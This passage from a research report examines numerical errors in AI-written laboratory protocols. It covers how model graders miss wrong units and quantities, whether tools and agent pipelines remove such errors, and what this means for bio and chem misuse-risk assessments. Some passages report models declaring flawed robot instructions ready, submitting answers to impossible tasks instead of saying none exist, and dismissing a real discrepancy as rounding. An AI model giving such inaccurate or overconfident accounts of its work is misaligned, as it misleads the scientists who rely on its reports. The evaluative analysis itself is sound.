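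The 20 tasks would also be a weak test of calculation even if the graders had checked every number. Only six of the 149 tasks are mainly quantitative, so a random sample of 20 would contain fewer than one of them on average. The two graders could have disagreed about every calculation and still had a high overall rate of agreement.

The graders had no tools or web search. This is probably a minor handicap for arithmetic, because recent models seldom get a single dilution wrong if they work it out in full. The greater risk is that a grader skips the calculation when the rubric doesn't require it. The lack of search matters more for values that a grader has to look up, such as the concentration at which a supplier sells an enzyme.

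*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, given a rubric, small, inexpensive models scored exam answers nearly the same as the most expensive models did. The official answer accounted for almost all of the rubric's benefit. Without a rubric, the graders gave higher scores and agreed less. These results are encouraging for a benchmark whose rubrics state every important number, but less so for one whose rubrics describe the reasoning in general terms.

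Graders may also pay too little attention to what a criterion says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the rubric criterion. The grader should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 17% of the answers by one model and 32% of those by another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been wrong, although the researchers checked them by hand. Two graders that both judge an answer by its general quality would often agree, whatever the criterion.

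Agreement with human experts is better evidence, but it applies only to the task that the experts checked. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an explanation identified the known error in a protocol, and it agreed with experts in 94% of 200 sampled cases. Grading full solutions seems to be harder than matching an explanation to a stated error. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses students' mathematics, no model gave the same mark as the experts more than 38% of the time. A second person using the same rubric came considerably closer to the experts' marks.

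### Rejecting the right value in a different unit

A grader that compares quantities in free text has to recognise that 95 °C and 368.15 K are the same temperature. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested whether a fact-checking model can do this with sentences from scientific papers. The model reads a source sentence and a summary of it, then labels the summary as correct or as having one of four kinds of error: a unit of the wrong type, an order-of-magnitude error, a smaller change or wrong comparison, or a claim that the source doesn't support.

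Zhang trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on this task. It did well, with an average F1 of 0.90 over the five labels. Zhang then took correct summaries and rewrote their quantities in equivalent units, for example 0.5 mol/L as 500 mmol/L. The model recognised only 66 of the 181 rewritten summaries (36.5%) as correct and labelled most of the others as order-of-magnitude errors. It had apparently learned that a very different number usually means a mistake, without taking the unit into account.

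The remedy was to add training examples in which a program had used a table of units to rewrite quantities in correct summaries. This didn't change the physical quantities, so the summaries kept the label "correct". Adding about 155 of these examples to the 1,200 in each training run raised accuracy on rewritten summaries from 36.5% to 98.2%. The model still detected real order-of-magnitude errors just as well, so it had not simply become more lenient.

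A rule-based program can easily convert units, but it first has to find the quantities in the text and work out which ones correspond. Zhang's rule-based checker accepted only 48% of the rewritten summaries, and combining its output with the trained model's didn't help. When a benchmark asks for a number and a unit on a separate line, this difficulty mostly disappears, and converting both answers before comparing them is the better choice.

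Larger models have less trouble with equivalent units, but DeepSeek V4-Flash, which had no special training for the task, still accepted only 83% of the rewritten summaries. If it graded a benchmark, it could wrongly mark down about one in six correct answers that use a different unit from the reference.

Zhang's definitions also show why checking only for order-of-magnitude errors isn't enough. A value counts as such an error if |log₁₀(answer/reference)| is at least 1. Changing 37 °C to 4 °C falls just short, with a ratio of 9.25 and a logarithm of 0.97. In kelvin, the ratio is only 1.12. Yet this change could easily ruin an experiment with an enzyme that works at 37 °C.

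### Tests with deliberately wrong quantities

The most direct way to test a grader is to put a known error into a good answer and see whether the score drops. Researchers have done this in several fields, but no published test seems to have put wrong quantities into answers about laboratory work and measured how often rubric graders or human experts marked them down. LabCompiler and the other benchmarks in the previous section tested models as protocol checkers, not as graders.

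Zhang's main test is the closest to this report's subject, because about a third of its sentences come from biomedical papers and many of the errors are wrong quantities. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 1.00 for wrong types of unit and 0.97 for order-of-magnitude errors, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. When the correct value is in the sentence next to the wrong one, strong models almost always detect the difference. Claude Opus 4.7's scores may be slightly too high, because it also decided the correct label for the 9% of items on which two other models disagreed.

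Graders did much worse in an older test. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports how often model graders missed errors that researchers had inserted into answers. In the table, an error counts as found if the score reflected it or the grader mentioned it in its written explanation.

| Inserted error | Answers | Missed with a plain prompt (%) | Missed with a prompt called "Axis" (%) |
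|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 74 | 55 | 54 |
| Wrong unit | 77 | 13 | 36 |
| Wrong formula | 88 | 18 | 22 |

Wrong numbers were the hardest errors to detect, and graders missed more than half of them. One likely reason is that a wrong unit or formula often conflicts with the rest of a calculation, whereas a wrong number in a factual statement may not conflict with anything. With the "Axis" prompt, the grader mentioned 16 wrong numbers in its explanations that its scores did not reflect, so anyone who looked only at the scores would not have known it had noticed them.

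The same study also used a scale from 1 to 10. In two versions of this test, only two or three of the 77 answers with wrong units got full marks, but 22 in one version and 17 in the other got 9 out of 10. A one-point deduction may be fair for one slip in an essay, but it would give 90% of the credit to a dilution with micrograms in place of milligrams, which is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Graders can also misjudge units even when they have the correct answers. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a hand check of 100 judgements by each of three models on school maths problems. Gemma 2 27B wrongly accepted 15 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly accepted 4, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10. All these mistakes involved units. The three models are old now, but the result shows that the choice of grader can make a model look better or worse at units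 than it is.

### Noticing an error and taking off enough marks

Current graders can give high marks to work with a serious error. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a test of seven graders, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on seven copies of a project based on earthquake data, each with a different error. In one copy, the headline gave a different main finding from the analysis. In another, the model lacked a correction for latitude that the project's paper described. The original project scored 95%, and only replacing the real data with random numbers lowered the mark substantially.

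The marks alone don't show whether the graders overlooked the other six errors or noticed them and took off little. Some, such as a broken reference to a table, deserve only a small deduction. But a wrong main finding is serious, and it did not substantially affect the marks either.

A grader can detect an error and still accept the answer. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds an answer if the weighted average of several checks is too low. The paper inserted eight kinds of error into correct answers, with 60 examples of each. Fixed rules stopped every error they were meant to find, while checks by a language model stopped 70% to 90%. The language model flagged a wrong aggregate, such as a total in place of an average, in 58 cases, but 11 of those answers still passed because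 the flag lowered only one part of the weighted average.

Rubrics for laboratory procedures have the same weakness. In the earlier PCR example, an answer that failed to double the primer still got 70%. A benchmark could avoid this by failing any answer that gets a critical value wrong. If the salt stock has to be between 14 and 16 mL, an answer with 150 mL would fail, however good its explanation. This rule should apply only to values with a known tolerance, or it would also reject sound alternatives.

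The database study also supports the earlier suspicion that a model's own mistakes are harder to find than inserted ones. The system withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced, so a test for laboratory graders should include both kinds of mistake.

Inserted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the calculation. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test using radiation dose worksheets, includes errors such as leaving out the factor for distance from the source. Its developers searched for such traces and found that in one part of the test, every correct worksheet had 11 steps and every faulty one had 10. A grader could judge all of those worksheets correctly by counting the steps, but some models still accepted faulty ones.

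### How reliable are human experts?

Benchmarks usually treat expert judgement as the standard, but experts may not recalculate every volume. The JoVE protocol for PCR was published with an enzyme concentration that is probably ten times too low. A reader who knows the method will use the right amount from habit and may never notice the error. Experienced scientists are therefore good at recognising a workable procedure but can miss errors in its numbers.

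Time is another obstacle. The BenchBench-Protocol results come from 13,410 answers, which would take a scientist more than 1,100 hours to grade at five minutes each, and five minutes is hardly enough to recalculate a full recipe. A practical compromise is for experts to work out the correct values and tolerances once for each task, and for a program or model to compare every answer with them. The experts' arithmetic then needs checking only once, and a mistake in it would be easier to find because it would make many good answers fail in the same place.

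## Does tool use remove numerical errors?

Tools can remove some kinds of numerical error almost completely, but a tool works only with the inputs the model gives it, and only if the model uses it. In OpenAI's protein experiment, GPT-5 wrote code that made some volumes a thousand times too small, and validation software approved the plate. The computer divided correctly, but GPT-5 had given it the wrong divisor.

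### Which tool removes which error?

| Tool | Errors it can remove | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code | arithmetic slips | a wrong formula or a wrong input |
| Unit-aware software | wrong conversions, and formulas whose units don't fit | 500 µM entered instead of 500 nM |
| Retrieval from documents | forgotten conventional values | a misprint, or a value for a different enzyme |
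| Rule check | a volume too large for the tube or too small for the pipette | a wrong volume within those limits |
| Robot simulator | a step that the equipment can't carry out | a step that runs smoothly and ruins the sample |

Unit-aware software stores each number with its unit and does the arithmetic on both. For the salt stock in the earlier buffer, an ordinary calculator given 150 × 500 / 5 returns 15,000. Unit-aware software given 150 mM × 500 mL / 5 M converts the 5 M to 5,000 mM and returns 15 mL. It also returns an error if a user tries to add a volume to a concentration. It would have converted GPT-5's 500 nL to 0.5 µL if GPT-5 had used the software's conversion function instead of dividing plain numbers. But it can't detect that someone has misread 500 nM as 500 µM, because both are valid concentrations.

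### A wrong molar mass

Suppose a scientist asks a model how to make 100 mL of 1 M calcium chloride, which contains 0.1 mol of the salt. Suppliers sell it in an anhydrous (dry) form with a molar mass of 110.98 g/mol, and as a dihydrate, which has two water molecules for each calcium and a molar mass of 147.01 g/mol. As with the magnesium chloride earlier, the right mass depends on which form is in the bottle:

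anhydrous: 0.1 mol × 110.98 g/mol = 11.10 g

dihydrate: 0.1 mol × 147.01 g/mol = 14.70 g

If the model assumes the anhydrous salt but the bottle contains the dihydrate, the solution will be about 25% too weak:

11.10 g / (147.01 g/mol × 0.1 L) = 0.755 M

None of the tools in the table reliably prevents this error. A calculator given the wrong molar mass still returns a precise answer, 11.10 g. Unit-aware software accepts either molar mass, since both are in grams per mole. A search for "calcium chloride" may return either form. A rule check passes 11.10 g because that amount is easy to weigh and dissolves in 100 mL. A robot can pipette the resulting weak solution without difficulty.

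The missing information is on the product's label. If the laboratory keeps an inventory that lists each product's molar mass, a program can check that the calculation uses that value. Without an inventory, the model still has to ask for this information or give both masses.

### The same models with and without chemistry tools

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on the same 1,078 chemistry tasks with and without tools, which is the clearest way to measure what tools contribute. The tasks include designing molecules, choosing reaction conditions, calculating energies and turning written procedures into structured protocols. With tools, the models could use 75 specialised tools, run Python code and look up chemicals by name. Programs graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the table shows average scores for some of the models.

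| Model | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.212 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.509 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.450 | 0.181 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.404 | 0.129 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.389 | 0.194 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.148 |

All 14 models at least doubled their scores with tools, but the best earned only a little over half of the available credit. None was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest current models might do better.

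Part of the gain doesn't come from removing errors, because some tasks are practically impossible without tools. In 50 of them, the model has to choose experiments and see their results, and it scores zero for conditions it hasn't tested. Another 20 require output files from a molecular simulation, and in the other 175, the model has to find energies, acidities or similar quantities that chemists often calculate with specialized software. These 245 tasks can account for at most 0.144 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.306, so more than half of the gain came from the remaining tasks.

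Using tools well also seems to be a separate skill from knowing chemistry. Gemma-4-26B-A4B ranked last of the 14 models without tools but ninth with them.

Tools helped little when only an experiment could supply the answer. In one group of tasks, models had to predict a reaction's yield to within 10 percentage points. The best model with tools scored 0.26, the same score it would have got by answering 83% every time. On one of these questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made seven tool calls that returned nothing about the yield, then answered 88% when the measured yield was 1%.

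The gain depends on the task. On ProtocolQA2, where a model has to find the error that ruined an experiment, tools raised the scores of the same models by only 3 to 8 percentage points. For plain arithmetic, a calculator should help weaker models most, since the best ones already calculate 97% to 100% of molecular weights correctly without tools if they reason at length.

### When the tool works and the answer is still wrong

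Liu and colleagues also looked at how models failed despite having tools. In one Crucible task, the model recommends conditions for a published reaction. It can propose up to ten sets and gets credit if one set matches all the recorded ingredients and comes within 10 °C of any recorded temperature. Scores ranged from 25% to 45%.

In one case, the chemists used DMAP, a common catalyst, in the solvent THF. MiMo-V2.6-Flash also chose DMAP, but it wrote a SMILES string with a side group at the wrong position. It ran the string through RDKit, a standard chemistry program, which returned it unchanged because it described a valid molecule. With the right structure, the model's tenth set of conditions would have been correct.

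Calculating the molar mass would not have exposed the mistake, because the two molecules contain the same atoms. Looking up "DMAP" by name probably would have. The model had a tool for this and used only five of its ten permitted tool calls, but it never looked up the name.

Models also overlooked warnings in the output of tools they did use. While converting a patent procedure into a structured protocol, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote the wrong chemical structure for 2,6-dimethylmorpholine, an ingredient that contains an oxygen atom. The software returned a formula with no oxygen, but the model carried on. The wrong molecule's molar mass is within 2% of the correct one's, so the calculated amounts would have looked normal.

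The same procedure also gave the amount of starting material as both 200 mg and 0.62 mmol, but by the software's molar mass, 200 mg is only 0.57 mmol. The model attributed the difference to rounding, but 9% is too large for that. The mistake was probably in the patent, since the model had identified the starting material correctly. A careful chemist would have mentioned the discrepancy to whoever was going to run the reaction.

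Other failures were set-up errors. To calculate the energy barrier of a reaction with a negative ion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose an approximation that handles the ion's loosely held electrons badly. The main calculations finished normally and gave −12.7 kcal/mol, but the reference value was −2.7 kcal/mol. All 14 models got some energy questions wrong even when every calculation finished and the model had computing time left.

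A tool can even introduce a unit error. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a conversion program to prepare a simulation of insulin, and the resulting file had a simulation box about 65 nm wide, ten times the correct width. One checking program accepted the file, but the simulation ran out of memory. The model found the cause and divided the box's dimensions by ten. With a box only twice the correct width, the simulation might have run without any warning.

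A model can also introduce errors when it copies a tool's results into its answer. GLM-5.3 once found ten valid solutions to a task and saved them in a file, then retyped more than 13,000 characters to submit them. A misplaced bracket made the whole answer unreadable, so it scored zero. A misplaced decimal point in a table of volumes would have been much harder to notice.

A model may also fail to report that a request is impossible. Seven of the design tasks had no solution, but the models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts instead of saying so. The laboratory equivalent is a request for 500 µM protein from a 20 µM stock. The model should say that no volume will work, and a tool can help only if the model reports the tool's result.

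### Looking up values in published protocols

Most of the remaining evidence is about systems that combine a language model with retrieval, planning, checks and other parts. If such a system does better than a plain model, the overall score doesn't show which part caused the improvement.

ProAgent is the simplest of these systems. Liu and colleagues built it for BioProBench to test whether access to the benchmark's protocols would correct the models' weaknesses. ProAgent identifies the type of task, searches the protocols, and passes the retrieved text to a language model. It stores the protocols in both small and large passages. A small passage may include "30 min" but leave out which cells the time applies to. A large one keeps that context but also includes more irrelevant numbers.

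ProAgent's 15-point lead on the multiple-choice questions is close to a best case, because the questions come from the same collection the agent searches. A scientist with a new enzyme or an unusual sample may find only similar protocols, and the model then has to judge whether the values in those protocols apply.

Retrieval also reproduces mistakes in its sources, such as the JoVE protocol's enzyme concentration, and it doesn't settle what an ambiguous value such as "200 µM nucleotides" means.

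*BioMARS 2.0* describes a more elaborate system with five parts. Language models run the first four, which extract the aim and constraints from the request, find a suitable paper, plan the steps and write them out. The fifth, called Critic, is a set of fixed rules that checks the final text against the plan for missing or reordered steps and numbers that don't agree. When the planning stage supports a value with a quotation, a program also checks that the quotation occurs in the paper.

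In the 47-task comparison described earlier, BioMARS had a higher average score out of 100 than FlashRAG, a simpler retrieval system, with each of the four language models.

| Language model | FlashRAG | BioMARS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.5 | 90.1 |

The score for keeping the source's parameters, out of a maximum of ten, rose by 2.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. For example, in a protocol for growing retinal tissue from mouse stem cells, BioMARS specified 5% oxygen for the first ten days and 20% after that, while FlashRAG omitted the oxygen level. Both systems retrieve documents, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the difference. But BioMARS also plans, writes and checks differently, so the scores don't isolate Critic's contribution.

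Critic's rules also can't correct errors in the source. If a paper says to dissolve 11.10 g of "calcium chloride" and the system copies this, the numbers agree and the protocol passes.

A further test covered 119 steps that BioMARS had converted into commands for its robot. BioMARS chose the right operations about 94% of the time with Qwen 3.6 Flash and 93% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it scored only 83% and 72% for details that the source had specified, such as the reagent and volume. With DeepSeek, one command to change the cells' medium named the wrong medium. BioMARS handled missing information much better, scoring 98% and 96%. If the source gave no volume, the system usually left the field empty instead of inventing a number, which is safer because a person can see that something is missing.

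### Rules and simulators for pipetting robots

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans an experiment, writes the robot's instructions and tests them in a virtual copy of the laboratory. One language model finds the supplier's protocol online, another plans the steps, and others criticise and correct the plan.

The prompts in the *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026) require every transfer to be at least 5 µL and every well to hold at most 100 µL. The plan must also include at least 10% extra of each reagent and show the arithmetic. In the PCR example, each 40 µL reaction contains 20 µL of a ready-made mix. Four reactions need 4 × 20 × 1.1 = 88 µL of the mix, which fits in one well, but five need 110 µL, which requires a second well.

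A plan can satisfy the volume limits and still have the wrong concentrations. Suppose the recipe calls for 3 µL of primer, which is below the 5 µL minimum. The correct fix is to multiply every ingredient's volume by 5/3. If a model instead adds 5 µL of primer and 2 µL less water, the transfer is large enough and the total volume is unchanged, but the primer concentration is 67% too high. PRISM's prompts ask the models to preserve concentrations, but the models have to apply that rule themselves and can get it wrong.

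Hsu and colleagues tested five models, each as a single model and as a team with separate critics. When the prompt gave the reagent volumes, nine of the ten combinations used them correctly. When the models had to calculate the volumes, only three combinations got them right: GPT-5 with critics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash without critics. This suggests that calculating the volumes was much harder for these 2025 models than copying them, though ten combinations are too few to show whether the critics helped.

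After this stage, the virtual laboratory detects collisions, missing plates and movements that the robot arm can't make, then sends the model a description of the problem. Five of six models at first left out the step of opening some machines' lids before inserting a plate, but all six produced instructions that passed the simulation within three runs.

In one test without the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a deliberately flawed plan and reviewed its own instructions several times. It found that two plates would end up in the same place, but it declared the instructions ready even though the robot following them would still have tried to put plates into closed machines. The test allows a direct comparison of checking with and without a tool, but only for one model and one protocol, and the errors were not numerical.

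The simulator can't detect a wrong concentration because it doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology. A protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed the simulation even though it omitted removing the plate's seal, a step the final measurement needed. The simulator also accepted "room temperature" settings that varied from 22 to 25 °C between models. The laboratory therefore has a researcher review each protocol after the simulation. PRISM produced a working PCR on the real robot, with a strong signal in the test wells and only background in the controls. This shows that the volumes in that run were good enough, but not how often they would be.

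The Labware-Layout Planner addresses the narrower problem of where to put tubes and plates on a pipetting robot. A language model lists the containers, and software then assigns positions that obey the user's rules. In one test, two dyes must not be next to each other. GPT-4o alone produced a valid layout in 26 of 50 runs, and all 24 failures broke this rule. With the planner, 34 of 50 runs produced a layout, and all 34 layouts were valid. In the other 16 runs, the software could not read GPT-4o's list of containers, so it did not assign positions.

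GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 50 runs with or without the planner, so the planner had no errors to remove. It did make the results more consistent, reducing the number of different layouts across the 50 runs from 11 to two. The test involved positions rather than amounts, but a calculator would probably have a similar effect on simple dilutions, greatly helping models that often make slips and adding almost nothing for those that don't.

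### Making the check compulsory

In all these systems, a check helps only if it runs. In *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a finite-state machine, rather than the language model, decides whether to run the check. This is a program that moves between fixed stages according to fixed rules. The model drafts a procedure, a second prompt reviews its science, and the model turns it into instructions for the equipment. A rule engine then compares every instruction with the limits of 22 laboratory instruments. If any value is out of range, the system blocks the instructions and sends them back for correction.

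The team compared this with other ways of using the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Physical compliance measures how well the instructions stay within the equipment's limits, and parameter accuracy measures how closely the values match a reference.

| System | Physical compliance (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.6 | 28.7 |
| ReAct | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Reflexion | 53.4 | 40.3 |
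| AutoGPT | 91.1 | 46.8 |
| BioProAgent | 95.6 | 61.0 |

The model alone almost always respected the equipment's limits because it wrote simple, cautious instructions, but fewer than a third of its parameters matched the reference. Even with BioProAgent, 39% of parameters did not match, although some of those values might work in practice.

ReAct, a common design in which the model reasons and calls tools in turn, had access to the same rule engine but often didn't call it. In a separate test with deliberately faulty instructions, Liu and colleagues prevented ReAct from finishing until its work passed the rule engine's checks. It got stuck repeating itself every time and never succeeded. The team attributes this to the large amount of equipment data that ReAct had to keep rereading. BioProAgent, which replaces most of this data with short labels, corrected 90% of the faulty cases.

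Removing the checks from BioProAgent lowered its compliance from 95.6% to 90.2%, and removing the finite-state machine lowered it to 4.9%. These figures measure compliance, so they don't show whether the checks made the parameters more accurate.

In one of the corrections, an instruction told a centrifuge to spin at 25,000 g, but its rotor had a limit of 15,000 g, so the system reduced the speed to 15,000 g. This protects the machine but may not suit the sample, because the speed the sample needs depends on the purpose of the step. If the step needs 25,000 g, the slower spin may leave some of the material suspended unless it also runs longer. If the right value was 2,500 g and someone had added a zero, the corrected speed is still six times the right value.

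BioProAgent can also ask the user to clarify a request. Without this step, its drafts' score for scientific quality fell from 59% to 40%. Removing the checks or the retrieval of background knowledge lowered it only to 56%. A language model assigned these scores to whole drafts, not just their numbers. Still, for the calcium chloride solution, asking the user which form is in the bottle would help more than a calculator.

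## What do numerical errors mean for dangerous-capability assessments?

AI companies and outside researchers assess whether new models could help someone misuse biology or chemistry. They can't let people try, so they mostly test ordinary laboratory skills and infer the risk from the results. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a typical example, argues that the same laboratory methods serve good and bad purposes, so a model that can explain why an experiment failed could also remove a technical barrier for people who mean harm.

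The inference has four steps:

1. The model does well on questions about planning or repairing laboratory procedures.
2. It can therefore plan or repair real procedures.
3. People who lack these skills will succeed more often with the model than without it. Assessors call this difference uplift.
4. The help would work just as well for a harmful purpose.

Numerical errors mainly affect the second and third steps. A model may correctly explain why a buffer needs salt but give a volume that ruins the buffer, in which case the explanation doesn't help someone who follows the advice.

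### When does a wrong number limit the help?

Novices are the most likely to fail because of a wrong number. If a model recommends 150 mL of salt stock for the earlier buffer instead of 15 mL, an experienced scientist will probably notice that the result is far too salty. A novice has no reason to doubt the number, and won't know which of thirty numbers to check when the experiment fails.

Trial and error can make up for some of this. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

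1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. This calculation holds for random mistakes, such as a badly pipetted volume. But a wrong number in the written procedure affects every attempt. Someone who made the magnesium stock with the wrong form of the salt could repeat the PCR ten times and be short of magnesium each time.

Repeated attempts therefore help only if the novice changes the right thing. Trying different annealing temperatures is easy because one run can test ten of them. Repeating a step is much harder when it takes weeks or uses up a scarce sample. The novice can also describe the failure to the model and ask for the cause, but even the best system on ProtocolQA2 often failed to identify it.

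Other errors barely matter, because many parameters have a wide tolerance and an expert who checks the procedure can correct errors in the others. A draft with three wrong volumes may still save an expert days of reading, but it could be useless to a beginner. The risk from a given error rate therefore depends on who is using the model.

Novices may also fail mostly for reasons other than wrong numbers, such as contaminating their samples. In that case, a model with perfect arithmetic would help them little more than one that makes mistakes. Numerical errors matter more when a laboratory robot carries out the procedure, because the robot handles samples steadily but dispenses exactly the volume it is given, even if that volume is wrong.

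### How scoring can shift the result

A benchmark score differs from the share of answers that would work in the laboratory:

share that would work = score − wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, but the grader passed 12% of all its answers despite a number that would ruin the experiment, and failed another 5% that would have worked. The true share of working answers is 43%. If the level for concern is 45%, the model crosses it only because the grader missed errors in the numbers. If the two percentages were swapped, the true share would be 57%, and the benchmark would understate the model's ability.

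Assessors often base the threshold for concern on how well experts answer the same questions. This partly corrects for a grader that overlooks wrong numbers, because it will overlook them in the experts' answers too. The comparison is still biased if models make more numerical errors than experts, or make them in more convincing prose.

### BioLP-bench in two risk reports

Ivanov's BioLP-bench has 800 test cases based on common laboratory protocols, each with a mistake that would make the experiment fail. Models have to identify that mistake among harmless changes. For example, someone might raise a PCR protocol's annealing temperature from 55 to 75 °C and lengthen its first heating step from one minute to two. Only the temperature change would spoil the reaction. BioLP-bench therefore partly tests whether models can identify which numbers have a narrow tolerance, an ability few other benchmarks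 measure.

Shanghai AI Lab ran it on 18 models in 2025, along with the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. The table shows some of the results.

| | BioLP-bench (%) | ProtocolQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 |

Only o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts on BioLP-bench, and no model did on ProtocolQA. The bar on BioLP-bench was also fairly low, since its experts needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some hands-on experience.

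The two tests rank these five models in nearly opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the experts on ProtocolQA but found only about half as many of the BioLP-bench errors as they did. Both tests are supposed to measure troubleshooting, so at least one must depend heavily on something else, such as the answer options or the grader. Assessors who used only one test could reach very different conclusions about the same model, depending on which one they chose.

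Shanghai AI Lab averaged the two error rates. The experts' average was (61.6 + 21.0)/2 = 41.3%, which the lab proposes as an early-warning line. A model would cross it by having a lower average. None of the models did, and the lowest average was o4-mini's, at about 45%. But the models had no tools and little help from careful prompting, and the lab suspects that some would already cross the line with tools and more careful prompting.

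Numbers matter in at least some of these questions. In a sample ProtocolQA question, a PCR step has yielded too little product, and the options include 1.25 µL of a 1 µM primer and 12.5 µL of a 10 µM primer. The answer given is the second, which supplies 125 pmol of primer, a hundred times as much as the first. Other options change a drying time. The lab does not report separate scores for questions like this, so we can't tell from the results whether models do better or worse on them than on the rest.

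Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used BioLP-bench to decide whether to release the weights of a programming model. The scores were much lower:

| Model | BioLP-bench (%) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0 |
| Code World Model | 17.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5 |

Most of the gap between the two reports probably comes from the choice of models. Meta tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models in the Shanghai report scored between 2.3% and 21.6%, much like Meta's four. Both models that beat the experts were proprietary.

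Grading may have contributed too, but there is no way to tell how much. Both teams graded answers with a language model they don't identify, and they tested no models in common, so their graders can't be compared directly. Output limits also differed. Meta allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens, while Shanghai AI Lab limited models without a reasoning mode to 4,096.

Meta's four models look far more capable on a multiple-choice test of molecular biology troubleshooting than on BioLP-bench. On BioLP-bench, even the best of them scored well below the experts' 38.4%, a figure that Meta does not give. On the multiple-choice test, Code World Model scored 32.7%, about the same as the experts' 33.0%, and the other three scored between 38.5% and 47.4%. A reader who saw only the multiple-choice results would conclude that these models match or beat experts at repairing laboratory work.

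Meta's conclusion depends less on such differences because it rests on a comparison between models. Code World Model did no better than models that people could already download, so Meta judged that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. A grader that misses wrong numbers would raise all four scores and might not change their order. But the comparison does not measure how much risk the existing models pose.

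### What a current system card measures

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that OpenAI tests troubleshooting because it thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially gaining the practical knowledge that people rarely write down. OpenAI uses four tests of such skills and compares each score with a level based on expert performance.

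Two of the tests require free-text answers about faulty protocols. One uses the 108 ProtocolQA questions without their answer options. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 protocols that PhD scientists had used themselves. The protocols are not available online, and any taken from a publication had to differ from the published version in several steps. The scientists added realistic mistakes, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample, and described the failed result.

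| Test | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Counting refusals as correct (%) | Expert level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, free text | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The expert level is the 80th-percentile score among 19 experts for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. GPT-6 Astra scores below that level on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, and above it on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. One would expect the opposite if the model relied mainly on remembering protocols, though the experts also found TroubleshootingBench harder.

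GPT-6 Astra's score on ProtocolQA with free-text answers is about half the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score with multiple-choice answers. The free-text score is probably a better guide to how much help a person would get in practice.

OpenAI gives no separate score for wrong concentrations, temperatures or volumes, and its one example of an inserted mistake is an error in technique. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have beaten the experts on TroubleshootingBench whether it did well or badly on numbers. Its overall score is also uncertain because it refused some questions for safety reasons. Counting all of those as correct raises the score by 15 points, so its score without refusals would be somewhere between the reported figure and the higher one.

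This uncertainty had little effect on the decision. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the expert level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as having High capability, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help towards a known severe threat. OpenAI describes this as a precaution that laboratory studies might later overturn. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the same choice a year earlier, made without definitive evidence that that model could give such help. Under a precautionary rule, a developer would need good evidence that numerical errors reliably stop novices before relaxing its safeguards, and a troubleshooting score does not provide that evidence.

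Numerical errors would also be a poor safeguard. A new model or a calculator can remove many of them within months, and a model whose weights are public can't be recalled.

### Do models help novices in a real laboratory?

The most direct test of the third step is to give people a laboratory and see whether a model helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks with low-risk materials, including pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials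 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

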